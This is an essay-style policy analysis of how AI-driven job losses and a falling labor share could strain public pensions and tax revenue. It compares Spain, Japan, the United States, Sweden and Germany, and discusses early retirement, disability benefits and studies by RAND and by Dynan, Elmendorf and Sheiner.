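When a fall in wages does reduce pensions, it takes a long time to do so. Diaz Saavedra and Diaz-Gimenez (2025) simulate this delay in Spain in *The decline of labor income is another challenge for public pensions*. In their overlapping-generations model, people of different ages work, save and retire, and their decisions affect wages and output. Labor income stays constant as a percentage of GDP in one scenario, while in the other it falls from 52 percent in 2018 to 40 percent in 2060.

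When wages fall as a share of output, payroll tax revenue drops at once but pension spending takes decades to adjust, so the deficit grows in the short and medium term. Diaz Saavedra and Diaz-Gimenez illustrate this with a 45-year-old whose salary falls from €40,000 to €35,000. The worker and the employer immediately contribute less, but the pension is based on the worker's last 25 years of earnings and will not start for another 22 years.

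The main Spanish social security contribution is 28.3 percent of pay, so the system loses about €1,400 a year, or €31,000 by the time the worker retires at 67. Earnings over the last 25 years, three at the old salary and 22 at the new one, then average €35,600. For someone with a full career, the yearly pension is about €4,400 lower than it would have been. After seven years of retirement, the lower pension payments have offset the lost contributions, and the system saves money from then on.

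The fall in pay is therefore mainly a problem of timing. In the long run it would reduce both revenue and spending, and it might shrink the deficit of a system whose promised pensions exceed what contributions can fund. But that could take more than forty years, because every pensioner would first need to have earned the lower wage for 25 years. Until then, Spain would have to borrow, raise taxes or cut pensions that people had already earned.

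The simulated decline is also slow, at 0.6 percent a year, a third of the rate in the worked example. It would still reduce revenue substantially. The Spanish research foundation FEDEA (2025) projects pension revenue of about 9 percent of GDP in 2050 without assuming this decline. If revenue fell in proportion to the labor share, and the share fell in a straight line, the system would collect about 1.6 percent of GDP less that year. The net loss would be smaller because some people would by then have retired on lower pensions.

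Díaz Saavedra and Díaz-Giménez (2025), in *La caída de la renta laboral, otro reto para las pensiones públicas*, the Spanish version of their article, add that the conclusions apply to defined contribution pay-as-you-go schemes as well as defined benefit ones. They are right about the delay, because a notional account also records contributions on past wages, and the state owes that balance even if current wages have fallen. They nevertheless recommend that Spain adopt a mixed system inspired by Sweden's, with notional accounts and compulsory funded savings. The notional accounts would tie each pension more closely to what the worker had paid in, but they would deal with a sudden loss of contributors only if the system could also reduce the balances.

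### Japan: a falling share with a growing wage bill

In a simulation of Japan, by contrast, a falling labor share reduces the tax increase that ageing requires. *Macroeconomic and fiscal implications of changes in the labor share* (Yamada 2025) also uses an overlapping-generations model, with a flat basic pension, an earnings-related pension, and public health and long-term care insurance. In the model, the government raises the consumption tax enough to balance its whole budget. With a constant labor share, ageing raises the required tax rate from 10 percent to almost 30 percent by 2070. If capital's share of income rises by 3 percentage points between 2025 and 2060, the rate needed in 2070 is 3.9 percentage points lower.

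In Yamada's model, higher returns on capital encourage people to save more. By 2070, total assets are 10.8 percent larger and output is 11.7 percent larger than they would be with a constant labor share. Labor's share is about 5 percent smaller, but because output is larger, the wage bill is almost 6 percent higher. Pension contributions would therefore rise. This result is consistent with the pay-as-you-go formula, in which the scheme's return increases whenever GDP grows by more than the labor share falls.

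Several features of the model favor this outcome. The number of people working does not depend on the labor share, so automation cannot put anyone out of a job. The change in the labor share is also small and slow, at 3 points in 35 years. More than half of the additional output comes from the equation Yamada uses to represent a higher capital share, because that equation makes the existing capital stock more productive. Additional saving contributes less, since 11 percent more capital raises output by only about 5 percent with these parameters. The result would be plausible if AI did raise productivity that much. If machines were only slightly better than the workers they replaced, output and the wage bill would grow much less.

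Yamada also suggests that a falling labor share makes pension cuts more effective, but the simulations do not really support this. With a constant labor share, reducing the earnings-related pension lowers the consumption tax needed in 2070 by 8.8 percentage points. With a falling share, the total reduction is 12.2 points, but 3.9 of these come from the falling share itself, which leaves 8.3 for the pension cut.

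The benefit also takes decades to arrive. In 2040 the consumption tax needed is only 0.2 points lower than with a constant share, because people need time to build up the extra capital. In Spain the problem is worst in the early decades, so even a country that could expect to reach Yamada's outcome eventually might face a difficult period first.

### United States: fixed taxes and a reserve

The Social Security Administration bases an American's starting benefit on past earnings, scaled up by the growth in national average wages. If average wages doubled between 2000 and the year a worker turned 60, each dollar earned in 2000 counts as two. The earnings brackets in the benefit formula also rise with average wages. From age 62, when people first become eligible, the benefit rises only with consumer prices.

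This combination makes Social Security sensitive to slow wage growth even if nobody loses a job. Older retirees' benefits normally fall behind wages every year, which saves the program money, but the savings shrink when wage growth slows. Suppose wages in the worked example had previously grown by 3 percent a year and people spend 20 years in retirement. After 20 years of wage growth at 1.2 percent, the average pension would be 18 percent higher relative to the average wage than before. Pensions would cost 14.9 against contributions of 12.6, leaving a gap of 2.3, or 1.3 percent of GDP.

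If 30 percent of jobs disappeared and average wages kept rising by 3 percent, the gap would be the full 5.4. New retirees' benefits would follow the high wages of the people still employed, and the formula would not reduce those benefits to account for the drop in contributors.

The payroll tax rate does not adjust either, so the trust funds would at first absorb the entire loss. A 10 percent fall in taxable payroll would add roughly $130 billion a year to Social Security's deficit, nearly doubling it, and exhaust the reserves considerably sooner. The automatic benefit cut that followed would apply to everyone drawing benefits, including 85-year-olds who had retired long before the wage bill fell behind. Congress could prevent the cut by raising the payroll tax on the remaining workers and their employers, or by using general revenue from taxpayers.

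### Sweden: fixed contributions and adjustable pensions

Sweden keeps the contribution rate fixed and lets pensions adjust. Pensions already in payment rise each year by the growth of the income index minus 1.6 percentage points. The index measures average earnings and also sets the growth of notional accounts. The pension agency subtracts the 1.6 points because it has already raised the starting pension to include 1.6 percent of yearly growth.

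If wages rose by 1.2 percent a year after inflation, as in the version of the example where everyone keeps a job, Swedish pensions already being paid would lose about 0.4 percent of their purchasing power each year, while American retirees would lose none. The Swedish rule thus passes part of a wage slowdown on to retirees within a year or two. Workers bear the rest because their accounts grow more slowly.

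The income index adjusts less well to lost jobs, because average earnings can keep rising while the number of contributors falls. Sweden handles this with a separate mechanism, in which the agency compares the system's assets with its liabilities every year. The assets are the reserve funds plus the estimated value of future contributions, which the agency calculates by multiplying current contributions by the average time between paying in a krona and receiving it back as a pension. If assets are smaller than liabilities, accounts and pensions grow more slowly until the two are back in balance. Since 2017 the agency has spread out the adjustment by applying only a third of the shortfall each year. If assets are 97 percent of liabilities, it reduces that year's indexation by about 1 percent.

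In the example with lost jobs, average wages grow by 3 percent a year and the number of workers shrinks by 1.8 percent. Once the reserves no longer covered the difference, the balancing mechanism would slow the growth of pension accounts toward 1.2 percent, the growth rate of the wage bill. In effect, Sweden would switch from the average-wage rule in the table to the wage-bill rule. Pensioners and current workers would share the loss roughly in proportion to their pension rights. The remaining workers would keep their higher pay and would not contribute a larger share of it.

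Sweden used the mechanism after the financial crisis, cutting pensions by 3.0 percent in 2010 and 4.3 percent in 2011. The first cut would have been deeper, but parliament changed the rules beforehand so that the agency would value the reserve funds at a three-year average. Parliament also reduced pensioners' taxes.

The mechanism is also limited in a long decline because the agency estimates future contributions from what the system collects now, without accounting for jobs that employers are likely to cut later. In a labor market that kept shrinking, each year's estimate would be too high and the agency would have to reduce indexation repeatedly. By contrast, Dognini finds that an optimal scheme would start to adjust before an expected slowdown, by lowering both the contributions of today's workers and the pensions of today's retirees. However, Dognini's model has no production and assumes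 that everyone knows future growth rates. A government in 2026 does not know whether its wage bill will fall behind output at all, and cutting pensions based on a forecast would be hard to defend if the forecast proved wrong.

### Germany: a loss shared by formula

In Germany, both the contribution rate and pensions can adjust. The value of a pension point normally rises every July with average gross wages. The increase applies to existing and new pensions, so slow wage growth limits increases for all pensioners within about a year and costs the system little.

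The formula includes two adjustments for the system's finances. One reduces the pension increase when the contribution rate has gone up. The other, called the sustainability factor, responds to the number of pensioners per contributor. If that ratio rises by 4 percent, pensions end up about 1 percent lower than they otherwise would be. The ratio rises when people live longer, but also when workers lose their jobs.

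With 30 percent fewer jobs in the worked example, the sustainability factor would leave pensions about 9 percent lower relative to average wages after 20 years. The contribution rate would still have to rise, which would hold pensions down further. With both effects, the rate would reach about 24.5 percent, compared with the 28.6 percent needed to protect pensions fully. Pensions would be 14 percent lower relative to wages than at the start, compared with 30 percent lower under a fixed contribution rate. The remaining workers, their employers and pensioners would all bear a substantial part of the loss.

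This calculation leaves out the federal subsidy to the pension system and a temporary guarantee. Under a law passed in December 2025, the standard pension may not fall below 48 percent of average earnings before 2032, both measured after social contributions. The federal government pays the additional cost of the guarantee from taxes. If many jobs were lost before 2032, the sustainability factor could not push pensions below that floor, and taxpayers would cover much of the reduction that pensioners would otherwise bear. German law also forbids cutting the euro value of pensions, so Germany could not make cuts like Sweden's in 2010 and 2011.

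### How far automatic rules can be relied on

Any rule that makes workers bear the loss eventually reaches the limit of what taxing wages can raise. Heer, Polito and Wickens (2026), in *Pension systems (un)sustainability and fiscal constraints*, estimate how much more pension revenue advanced economies could raise by taxing labor. They find large differences between countries, but conclude that most have little room to raise more over the next 30 years. Their calculations concern ageing populations, not AI. If a country close to that limit loses part of its wage bill, a higher contribution rate may bring in hardly any extra revenue.

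In *Social Reforms in the AI Transformation*, Küsters and Kullas (2026) propose a different kind of automatic rule for Germany, where they expect social insurance to be more than €50 billion short in 2027. They want the law to require regular checks on whether AI is reducing the wage share and the contribution base, and a formal review whenever either passes a set threshold. The German formula already adjusts when there are fewer contributors, but it can only divide the loss between contributors and pensioners. A review could also consider revenue from sources other than wages. The government might not act on the review, however, and choosing a threshold would be difficult because the wage share also moves with the business cycle.

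Governments also change automatic rules when the results become unpopular. In 2013 Spain introduced an index that limited yearly pension increases to what the system could afford, with a minimum of 0.25 percent, and a sustainability factor that would lower starting pensions as people lived longer. According to IESE, a Spanish business school, the reforms strengthened the system's finances but lowered real pensions. The government reversed them in 2021 and again raised pensions with inflation. FEDEA estimates that this reversal adds 3.8 percent of GDP to the pension deficit in 2050, bringing it to 8.3 percent before other reforms. The increase is larger than the 3 percent of GDP that the pension system loses in the worked example when 30 percent of jobs disappear.

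## Displaced workers who retire early or lose contribution years

Some workers who permanently lose their jobs spend years without earnings and reach retirement with a smaller pension, which eventually saves the scheme money at their expense. Others stop looking for work and live on a disability benefit or an early pension. Early pensions cost the scheme money straight away.

### How missing years reduce a pension

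US Social Security averages a worker's 35 highest years of wage-indexed earnings, counting a zero for each year short of 35, according to the Congressional Research Service. For people turning 62 in 2026, the monthly benefit is 90 percent of the first $1,286 of average monthly earnings, plus 32 percent of earnings between $1,286 and $7,749, plus 15 percent of anything above that.

Suppose a woman earns $69,900 a year after indexing, which is about the national average. With 35 such years, she averages $5,825 a month and gets $2,609.80 at the full retirement age of 67, a case that appears in the Social Security Administration's *Benefit Calculation Examples for Workers Retiring in 2026*. If she instead starts work at 22, loses her job at 45 and never works again, she has 23 years of earnings and 12 zeros:

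- Average monthly earnings: $5,825 × 23/35 = $3,827
- Monthly benefit: 90% × $1,286 + 32% × ($3,827 − $1,286) = $1,970

Her average earnings fall by a third, but her benefit falls by only a quarter because she keeps all of the earnings that Social Security replaces at 90 percent. Each missing year reduces her benefit by about $53 a month. If she claims at 62 instead of 67, Social Security permanently reduces the benefit by another 30 percent, to $1,379. The table shows the same calculation for people who earn half as much and twice as much.

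| Yearly earnings | 35 years of work, claims at 67 | Displaced at 45, claims at 67 | Loss | Displaced at 45, claims at 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $34,950 | $1,678 | $1,358 | 19% | $950 |
| $69,900 | $2,610 | $1,970 | 24% | $1,379 |
| $139,800 | $3,811 | $3,195 | 16% | $2,236 |

The average earner loses the largest share of their benefit, because low earners get most of theirs from the 90 percent band and high earners lose mainly earnings that count at only 15 percent.

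The age at which someone loses work matters even more. By 57, a person who started work at 22 has the 35 years of earnings that US Social Security counts, so losing a job after that barely affects the full benefit, although it may force an early claim. People who work less than ten years generally get no retirement benefit of their own. If AI mainly stops young people from being hired, its worst effects on American pensions could take four decades to appear.

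The German points system has no such slack, because every year of contributions counts toward the pension. The same average earner would have 23 points instead of 45, and a pension of €978 a month instead of €1,913, before any credits for unemployment.

### Credits and minimum pensions

Most rich countries credit workers with pension contributions for at least the first part of a spell of unemployment, and minimum or residence-based pensions support people with short contribution records. The OECD's *Impact of unemployment breaks on pension entitlements* simulates that, on average, five years of unemployment lower an average earner's pension by 7 percent, while starting work five years late and then spending ten years unemployed lowers it by 22 percent. The missing years make up about 11.5 and 34 percent of a full career, so these rules offset between a third and two-fifths of the loss.

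The effect of a five-year career break varies widely between countries. It doesn't reduce pensions in Ireland, where the basic pension is unaffected, or in the United States, where a full career is longer than the 35 years that count. In Latvia, which partly covers the first year and none of the rest, the loss is at least 11 percent. Minimum pensions often protect low earners better, but they can also cause sudden losses for workers who fall just short of the eligibility threshold. In Germany, a long break hurts low earners more than average earners because it leaves them with too few contribution years to qualify for a supplement to small pensions.

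These OECD simulations understate the pension losses from permanent displacement because they assume that people lose their jobs at 35 and later return to full-time work until they retire. Someone displaced at 45 who never returns to work has a contribution gap of more than twenty years, and credits that cover an initial period of unemployment would leave most of it unfilled.

Governments could extend pension credits for displaced workers. Many already give credits to parents, and mandatory pension systems offset about half of the pension a mother of two would otherwise lose from a five-year break, according to the OECD. Nine countries give parents credits or bonuses even if they never stopped working. Pension rights can therefore accrue without wages. In the Spanish simulation, however, the deficit eventually shrinks because people who earned less receive smaller pensions. Full credits for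 displaced workers would remove that saving, and the remaining contributors would have to pay for the credits unless the government funded them from taxes.

Another approach is to help people back into work sooner. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) discusses wage insurance, which the United States used to offer workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade. If the new job paid less, the government covered half the difference for up to two years. Studies found that the program raised employment and earnings in the short run. Wage insurance would also keep pension contributions coming in, but only if there were jobs for people to take.

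### Early retirement in the 1970s and 1980s

When European industry shed workers after the oil shocks, several governments encouraged older people to leave work, and some also hoped this would open jobs for the young. In 1981 the French prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, urged workers in Lille to retire at 55 "in order to provide jobs for your sons and daughters." Two years later France lowered its normal retirement age from 65 to 60.

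From 1977, Britain's Job Release Scheme paid a flat allowance to people close to pension age who gave up their jobs, if their employer hired someone from the unemployment register. *Releasing Jobs for the Young?* (Banks, Blundell and colleagues, 2010) recounts a 1979 debate in which a member of Parliament called for a lower age limit, partly because of the rapid development of microcomputers.

Ministers worried about the cost. According to Hansard (1981), the record of parliamentary debates, opening the scheme to men at 60 and women at 55 would have cost a net £165 million in the first year and £365 million in the third. That estimate assumed that unemployed people on benefits would fill the vacated jobs. Five years later, a minister said that lowering the age from 64 to 60 would cost £132 million in the first year and create about 50,000 openings, and called the scheme effective but costly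 (Hansard, 1986).

The cost of any such policy depends on how many vacated jobs go to unemployed people. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a pension is half the average wage and contributions are 20 percent of wages, and that unemployment benefit is 40 percent of the average wage. If nobody fills the retiree's job, each year of early retirement costs the state 70 percent of an average wage in pension and lost contributions. If unemployed people fill half of the jobs, the net cost falls to 40 percent. If they fill three-quarters, as British officials assumed when they considered a lower pension age for men, it falls to 25 percent. The pension scheme would still bear a cost of at least half an average wage, because the savings on unemployment benefit go to a different budget. Reducing early pensions to reflect the longer retirement would shift much of the cost to the retirees.

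*Introduction and Summary* (Gruber, Milligan and Wise, 2010) reviews studies of twelve countries and finds no evidence that early retirement created jobs for the young. Denmark introduced an early retirement benefit in 1979, and by 1983 the employment rate of men aged 61 to 65 had fallen by almost 23 percentage points. The rate for people aged 20 to 24 also fell, by about 4 points. When older people's employment later recovered across the twelve countries, it rose by an average of 8.1 points and youth employment rose by 4.7 points, after adjusting for economic conditions.

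Old and young workers both do badly in recessions, so these figures don't prove that early retirement harmed the young. The comparison between Britain and France is more persuasive. Employment among older men fell similarly in both countries until 1983. It then stabilized in Britain at about 50 percent of men aged 60 to 64, but kept falling in France, to 14 percent in 2000. If retirements freed many jobs for the young, youth unemployment should have fallen in France relative to Britain, but it moved in much the same way in both countries. Banks and colleagues also found no sign that the Job Release Scheme helped the young, although they couldn't rule out a short-run effect.

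### Disability benefits as a way out of work

As the Job Release Scheme wound down, disability benefits became a major route out of work for older people in Britain. The number of recipients aged 50 and over rose sharply for about a decade. A stricter health test in 1995 stopped the growth but did not reverse it.

Americans also turn to disability insurance when jobs are scarce. The Great Recession led to almost a million additional applications, of which about 42 percent succeeded. Each additional application had an expected cost of nearly $100,000 in cash benefits and Medicare, so a large wave of displacement could be expensive.

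Industrial robots, however, seem to have reduced applications for disability insurance. In *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026) compared changes in applications between 2004 and 2016 across 557 local labor markets. Places that adopted more robots might have differed in other ways, so the researchers predicted adoption from each area's industries in 1970 and the earlier spread of robots through the same industries in Europe. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers reduced yearly applications by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents, or three-quarters of a percent. Among people aged 55 to 64, the reduction was about 13 per 100,000.

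Over the whole period, that amounts to roughly 35,000 fewer applications a year. The expected saving is $3.4 billion for each year's applications, with a margin of error from $1.1 billion to $5.7 billion. The results fit two explanations, that robots took over some of the heavy and dangerous tasks and that older workers in the affected areas were more likely to stay employed.

The evidence comes mainly from car manufacturing, which installed 81 percent of new robots in the United States in those years. The result also depends on the period studied. Comparisons that end in 2013 show no fall in applications, and employment in the affected areas declined early in the period before it recovered. Altindag and colleagues acknowledge that earlier episodes with more displacement could have had a different effect. Other research has found that some workers displaced by robots or Chinese imports began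 receiving disability benefits.

The result shows that automation doesn't necessarily push people onto disability insurance, but it is a poor basis for predicting the effects of AI in offices. Accountants do little heavy lifting, so software that takes over part of their work can't prevent many injuries. If large numbers of accountants lost their jobs to AI, the effect on disability claims would probably be closer to that of a recession.

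### Older workers and AI so far

Early signs suggest that AI is shortening some careers. In *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, Sanzenbacher (2026) used US survey data on the same people a year apart to measure how many workers aged 55 and over had stopped working. He compared the results before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, across occupations that differ in how well AI can do their tasks.

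Before then, older workers in highly exposed jobs were less likely than others to stop working, even after allowing for education and pay. That advantage has since almost disappeared. The estimates imply that a computer programmer's chance of being out of work a year later rose from 8.7 to 11.1 percent, and an accountant's from 9.9 to 12.1 percent. For painters, whose work AI can barely do, the chance rose only from 13.5 to 13.7 percent.

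Much of the increase consists of people who are unemployed and still looking for work, and Sanzenbacher found no significant rise in retirement. How much their pensions suffer will depend on whether they find new jobs, and older people search for longer. Pizzinelli and Tavares (2025), in *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, calculate from 2010 to 2019 data that unemployed American men with degrees took just under three months to find a job when young and about two months longer at 55 or over.

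The study can't establish that AI caused these exits. Sanzenbacher notes that cuts to government research spending may have hit the same occupations, while hiring by AI start-ups may be masking some of the harm from AI. Higher interest rates could also account for part of the rise, as with the missing white-collar jobs.

Older workers also have some protection. Pizzinelli and Tavares find that they are more likely than younger workers to hold jobs in which AI would probably help them. The early effects seem strongest among the young. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) cites research in which employment of early-career workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to others. It also notes that experienced workers may be safer because they know things that are hard to write down.

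### Lowering the retirement age when work is scarce

The European experience suggests that early retirement is a poor way to create jobs. People who stay in work spend their earnings, which supports other jobs, so economists call the belief in a fixed number of jobs the "lump of labor" fallacy. But the European evidence comes from economies where most people who wanted work eventually found it. The same reasoning might not hold if AI kept the demand for labor low for decades.

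Dynan and colleagues consider a scenario in which AI gradually raises US unemployment by 2 percentage points and lowers labor force participation by 4 points. They suggest that policymakers might then lower the eligibility ages for full Social Security benefits and Medicare. This has a precedent in the 1930s, when unemployment stayed above 14 percent for a decade and one aim of Social Security was to draw older workers out of the labor force.

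Lowering the retirement age would help only if older workers retired earlier in response and displaced workers could do the jobs they left. The second condition looks doubtful when AI causes the displacement. An employer might automate a retiring translator's job instead of filling it. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* also cites data showing that firms that adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22 percent, and a 23-year-old looking for a first job can rarely replace a senior engineer.

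Lowering the full retirement age would also be expensive. Under current adjustments for claiming age, moving it from 67 back to 65 would raise monthly benefits by 14 to 17 percent for anyone who claims between 62 and 67. Social Security's retirement fund is already due to run out in 2032.

Early pensions are easier to justify as support for older people who have little chance of working again. German research cited by Dynan and colleagues found that long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who retired from a job did not. A government could limit early pensions to this group, which would cost far less than lowering the pension age for everyone and would not draw people out of jobs they still had. It could also make the program temporary. France made retirement at 60 a permanent rule, but Britain's Job Release Scheme was temporary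 and closed to new applicants in 1988, once unemployment was falling.

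## Whether a richer economy can fail to fund its welfare state

If AI replaced many workers while making the economy larger, a country could produce more than enough to support its old people and still be unable to pay their pensions under its current laws. Getting the output to pensioners depends on what the state can legally tax and who has the power to change that. Optimists about AI and the welfare state are usually thinking of output, while pessimists are thinking of tax revenue, so both can be right.

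*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario for the United States in which GDP is growing by 15 percent a year by 2030. Over the same few years, the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent, and nearly one in five workers in cognitive jobs becomes unemployed. With that fall in the labor share, GDP would have to grow by a third to keep the wage bill unchanged.

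### Enough output to go around

Nicholas Barr, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that pensioners need goods and services, and that money is useful to them only if there are goods and services to buy. Hardly anyone can store these decades ahead, so other people must produce a retiree's food and medical care when she needs them. Barr concludes that every pension is a claim on future output, whether a worker buys shares or earns a government promise of future benefits.

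If a shrinking workforce produces too little, pay-as-you-go and funded pensions both become harder to pay. A pay-as-you-go scheme has to cut pensions or raise contributions. In a funded scheme, many retirees sell assets to fewer workers, so asset prices fall or the prices of goods rise. Barr made this argument about ageing populations and concluded that anything that raises output makes both types of pension easier to pay.

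AI could raise output a great deal. In the earlier example with 30 percent job losses, pensions that keep pace with average wages cost 10 percent of GDP both at the start and 20 years later, so the economy can afford them as easily as before. The scheme runs short only because its revenue comes from wages.

In *AI could destroy the labor market*, Matt Bruenig (2026), an American writer on welfare policy, argues that governments already know how to deal with this. He separates AI's direct effects on things like education from its effects on the distribution of income. He argues that the direct effects are hard to predict and will need specific remedies, but he thinks established social democratic policies "will work perfectly fine" for the distribution of income. He sees the search for exotic new policies as a sign of how poor American policymaking has become.

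Rich countries already support large numbers of people without wages. Social Security alone pays 71 million Americans. A government can send monthly payments to displaced 50-year-olds the same way it sends them to 70-year-olds, and administering the benefits doesn't limit how many people it can pay.

*We may miss the sweatshops*, published in The Argument, as Bruenig's article was, makes a case that automation would make the welfare state easier to run. It points out that real scarcity limits taxes and benefits today, and that voters worry about discouraging work. If human labor became less valuable, discouraging it would do less economic harm. That seems right for an economy in which machines do nearly everything, but less convincing for a long transition. If AI did the accounts but hospitals still needed nurses, high taxes on nurses' pay could lead some of them to quit jobs that nobody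 else could do.

### What the law lets the state collect

A government can tax only what the law specifies, not output as such, and for pensions that is mostly wages. Unless legislators change the law, revenue depends on the legal form that income takes.

An American job that pays $100,000 in 2026 costs the employer $107,650, including the employer's half of the payroll tax. An unmarried worker with no other income owes about $13,170 in federal income tax. Suppose AI takes over the job at negligible cost and the worker never finds another. The table shows the federal revenue in each case, before any tax on dividends or capital gains.

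| Where the money goes | While the worker has the job | Savings become company profit | Savings go into lower prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security | $12,400 | $0 | $0 |
| Medicare hospital insurance | $2,900 | $0 | $0 |
| General budget | $13,170 | $22,607 | $0 |
| Total | $28,470 | $22,607 | $0 |

If the savings become profit, the company pays 21 percent corporate tax on them. The general budget gains $9,400, but Social Security and Medicare lose about $15,300, so the federal government loses about $5,900 overall. For a job paying $400,000, the general budget would lose too, by about $15,500, because the income tax on that salary exceeds the corporate tax on the savings.

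Whether legislators would change the tax base in time depends on politics. Dynan and colleagues suggest that capital owners would gain political power if they received a much larger share of national income. They quote Trammell and Patel, who expect most people to lose political power once they lose economic power and think only redistributing capital itself would prevent this.

That forecast may be too bleak. Displaced workers and pensioners would still be able to vote, and Social Security has unusual political protection because Americans regard their benefits as earned. But that protection works better against proposed benefit cuts than against a slow loss of revenue that nobody voted for. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) who wrote the paper with Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner, told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress dealing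 with AI's effect on taxes and spending.

### RAND: lost wages and the price of AI

*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a RAND report by Price and Suresh (2026), simulates US federal revenue under existing tax law in four scenarios. The scenarios differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell AI for about what it costs to run.

| | Monopoly prices | AI sold at cost |
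|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers find new jobs | A temporary loss of labor taxes, while AI profits add corporate tax | A temporary loss of labor taxes, with little new profit to tax |
| They find no new jobs | Most of the lost wages become profits, which the government taxes more lightly | The government loses the tax on wages and may lose corporate tax too |

Price and Suresh apply the framework to a hypothetical economy where AI displaces all human labor and a transitional one where it displaces 10 percent of the workforce. They find federal revenue highly vulnerable. Even if displaced workers moved into jobs with similar pay, the fiscal shock would be equivalent to a recession. If monopolists owned the AI and turned wages into profit, corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor.

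Price and Suresh report that individual taxes and payroll taxes supplied 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a later RAND brief by Wenger, Price and Martineau (2026), puts the share from taxes on labor at about two-thirds. The first figure is presumably higher because individuals also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains and business profits.

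As a rough estimate, if displaced workers found no new jobs and labor income fell by 10 percent, the government would lose 10 percent of the two-thirds of its revenue that comes from taxing labor, or about 6.7 percent of the total. If all the lost wages became profits and the government taxed profits at half the rate it taxes wages, it would recover half of that loss.

| Labor income lost | Lost wages become profits | AI sold at cost |
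|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.3% of federal revenue | −6.7% |
| 100% | −33% | −67% |

The losses in the first row come to about $160 billion and $310 billion a year, based on ITIF's starting figure of $4.7 trillion in revenue. The estimate assumes that output does not grow and that displaced workers pay tax at the average rate. Wenger expects AI to displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, software developers, analysts and financial professionals hit hardest. Workers in these jobs pay higher income tax rates than most, so the loss could be larger.

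Cheap AI reduces tax revenue more than expensive AI does, because the competition that lowers its price also removes the supplier's profit. Suppose an accounting firm charges its clients $10 million a year and spends most of that on salaries. If only one company had an AI that could do the work, and running it cost $1 million, the company could charge $9 million and pay tax on a profit of $8 million. With several rival suppliers, the price would drop to little more than $1 million. Clients would save almost $9 million, but there would be hardly any salaries or profits left to tax.

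Clients would spend the savings on other things, and that spending would create taxable income if it led people and firms to produce more. Price and Suresh worry about prices falling across the economy. GDP in dollars could then shrink, along with tax receipts, even if the country produced as much as before. This would be a particular problem for Social Security, because the law raises benefits when consumer prices rise but does not lower them when prices fall.

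*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) reaches a compatible result by a different method. It estimates how productive AI would have to be to finance a basic income costing 11 percent of GDP. At present tax levels, AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation. The threshold is lower when a few firms dominate the market, because they earn larger profits.

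This does not make monopoly better for the public, because when AI is sold at cost, people get the gains through lower prices without waiting for a government to tax and redistribute them. But a retiree living mostly on Social Security could still end up worse off if her benefit were cut by more than lower prices saved her. A tax on consumption could reach some of the gains that US income and payroll taxes would miss.

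### Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner: lower debt than projected

Dynan and colleagues find a much more favorable result for the federal budget. They start from the CBO's projection that federal debt held by the public will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056, and add four illustrative AI scenarios.

| Extra productivity growth a year | Reduction in workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years compared with the CBO's projection, in points of GDP |
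|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to existing income | −39 |
| 0.5 points | None | The top fifth, from labor and capital | −49 |
| 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth, from labor and capital | −49 |
| 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the top fifth | −49 |

The last row is their fourth scenario, in which they suggest policymakers might lower the retirement age. GDP is 35 percent larger after 30 years than it would have been without AI, and workers who keep their jobs earn no more. Debt would still reach 126 percent of GDP, well above its present level but far below the CBO's projection.

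The scenario has twice the extra productivity growth of the others, yet debt ends up no further below the CBO's projection than in the second and third, because the government taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate the tax rate in several steps:

- On new investments that earn just enough to cover the cost of funding them, they put the rate at about 10 percent.
- On existing assets and unusually high profits, they combine the 21 percent corporate tax with an effective capital gains tax of 9 percent: 1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) = 28 percent.
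- They assume that half of the income from AI is of each type, which gives 19 percent, and lower this to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion.

By comparison, households in the top fifth pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent. If the extra income in the fourth scenario went to both labor and capital and the government taxed it at that higher rate, debt would be 94 percentage points of GDP lower than projected instead of 49. The lighter taxation of capital therefore adds 45 percent of GDP to the debt.

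Even so, collecting 15 percent of a large amount of new income would raise a lot of money. But households pay 20.6 percent on average, so adding income equal to 35 percent of GDP at 15 percent would lower the overall average to about 19 percent. Revenue would grow more slowly than the economy, so the improvement on the CBO's debt projection must come from elsewhere.

Most of the fiscal improvement comes from spending that grows more slowly than GDP. In the first scenario, where the paper gives a breakdown, slower growth in non-interest spending accounts for 30 of the 39 points. Higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for 2, and the combined effect of faster growth and higher interest rates on existing debt accounts for the other 7. US Social Security raises benefits only with prices once people have retired, so a productivity boom doesn't increase the real value of existing retirees' benefits.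 In the fourth scenario, a pension that got no share of the extra growth would end up 26 percent smaller relative to GDP than it would without AI.

Congress might not allow the projected fiscal improvement. In *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, a summary of their paper, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner say that much of it depends on spending patterns that do not fit policymakers' past behavior. Spending on benefit programs other than Social Security and health care has shown no trend as a share of GDP for six decades. If politicians gave pensioners and public services a share of the growth, as they often have, much of the improvement would disappear.

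### How far the two studies disagree

RAND estimates revenue losses, while debt in Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario rises by less than the CBO projects, but the two studies nearly agree about tax rates. A 15 percent rate on capital is 42 percent below the 25.9 percent rate on labor, and Price and Suresh think corporate rates would have to roughly double to match those on labor. The main difference is that RAND focuses on existing wages that disappear, while Dynan and colleagues calculate the tax on new income added to existing wages.

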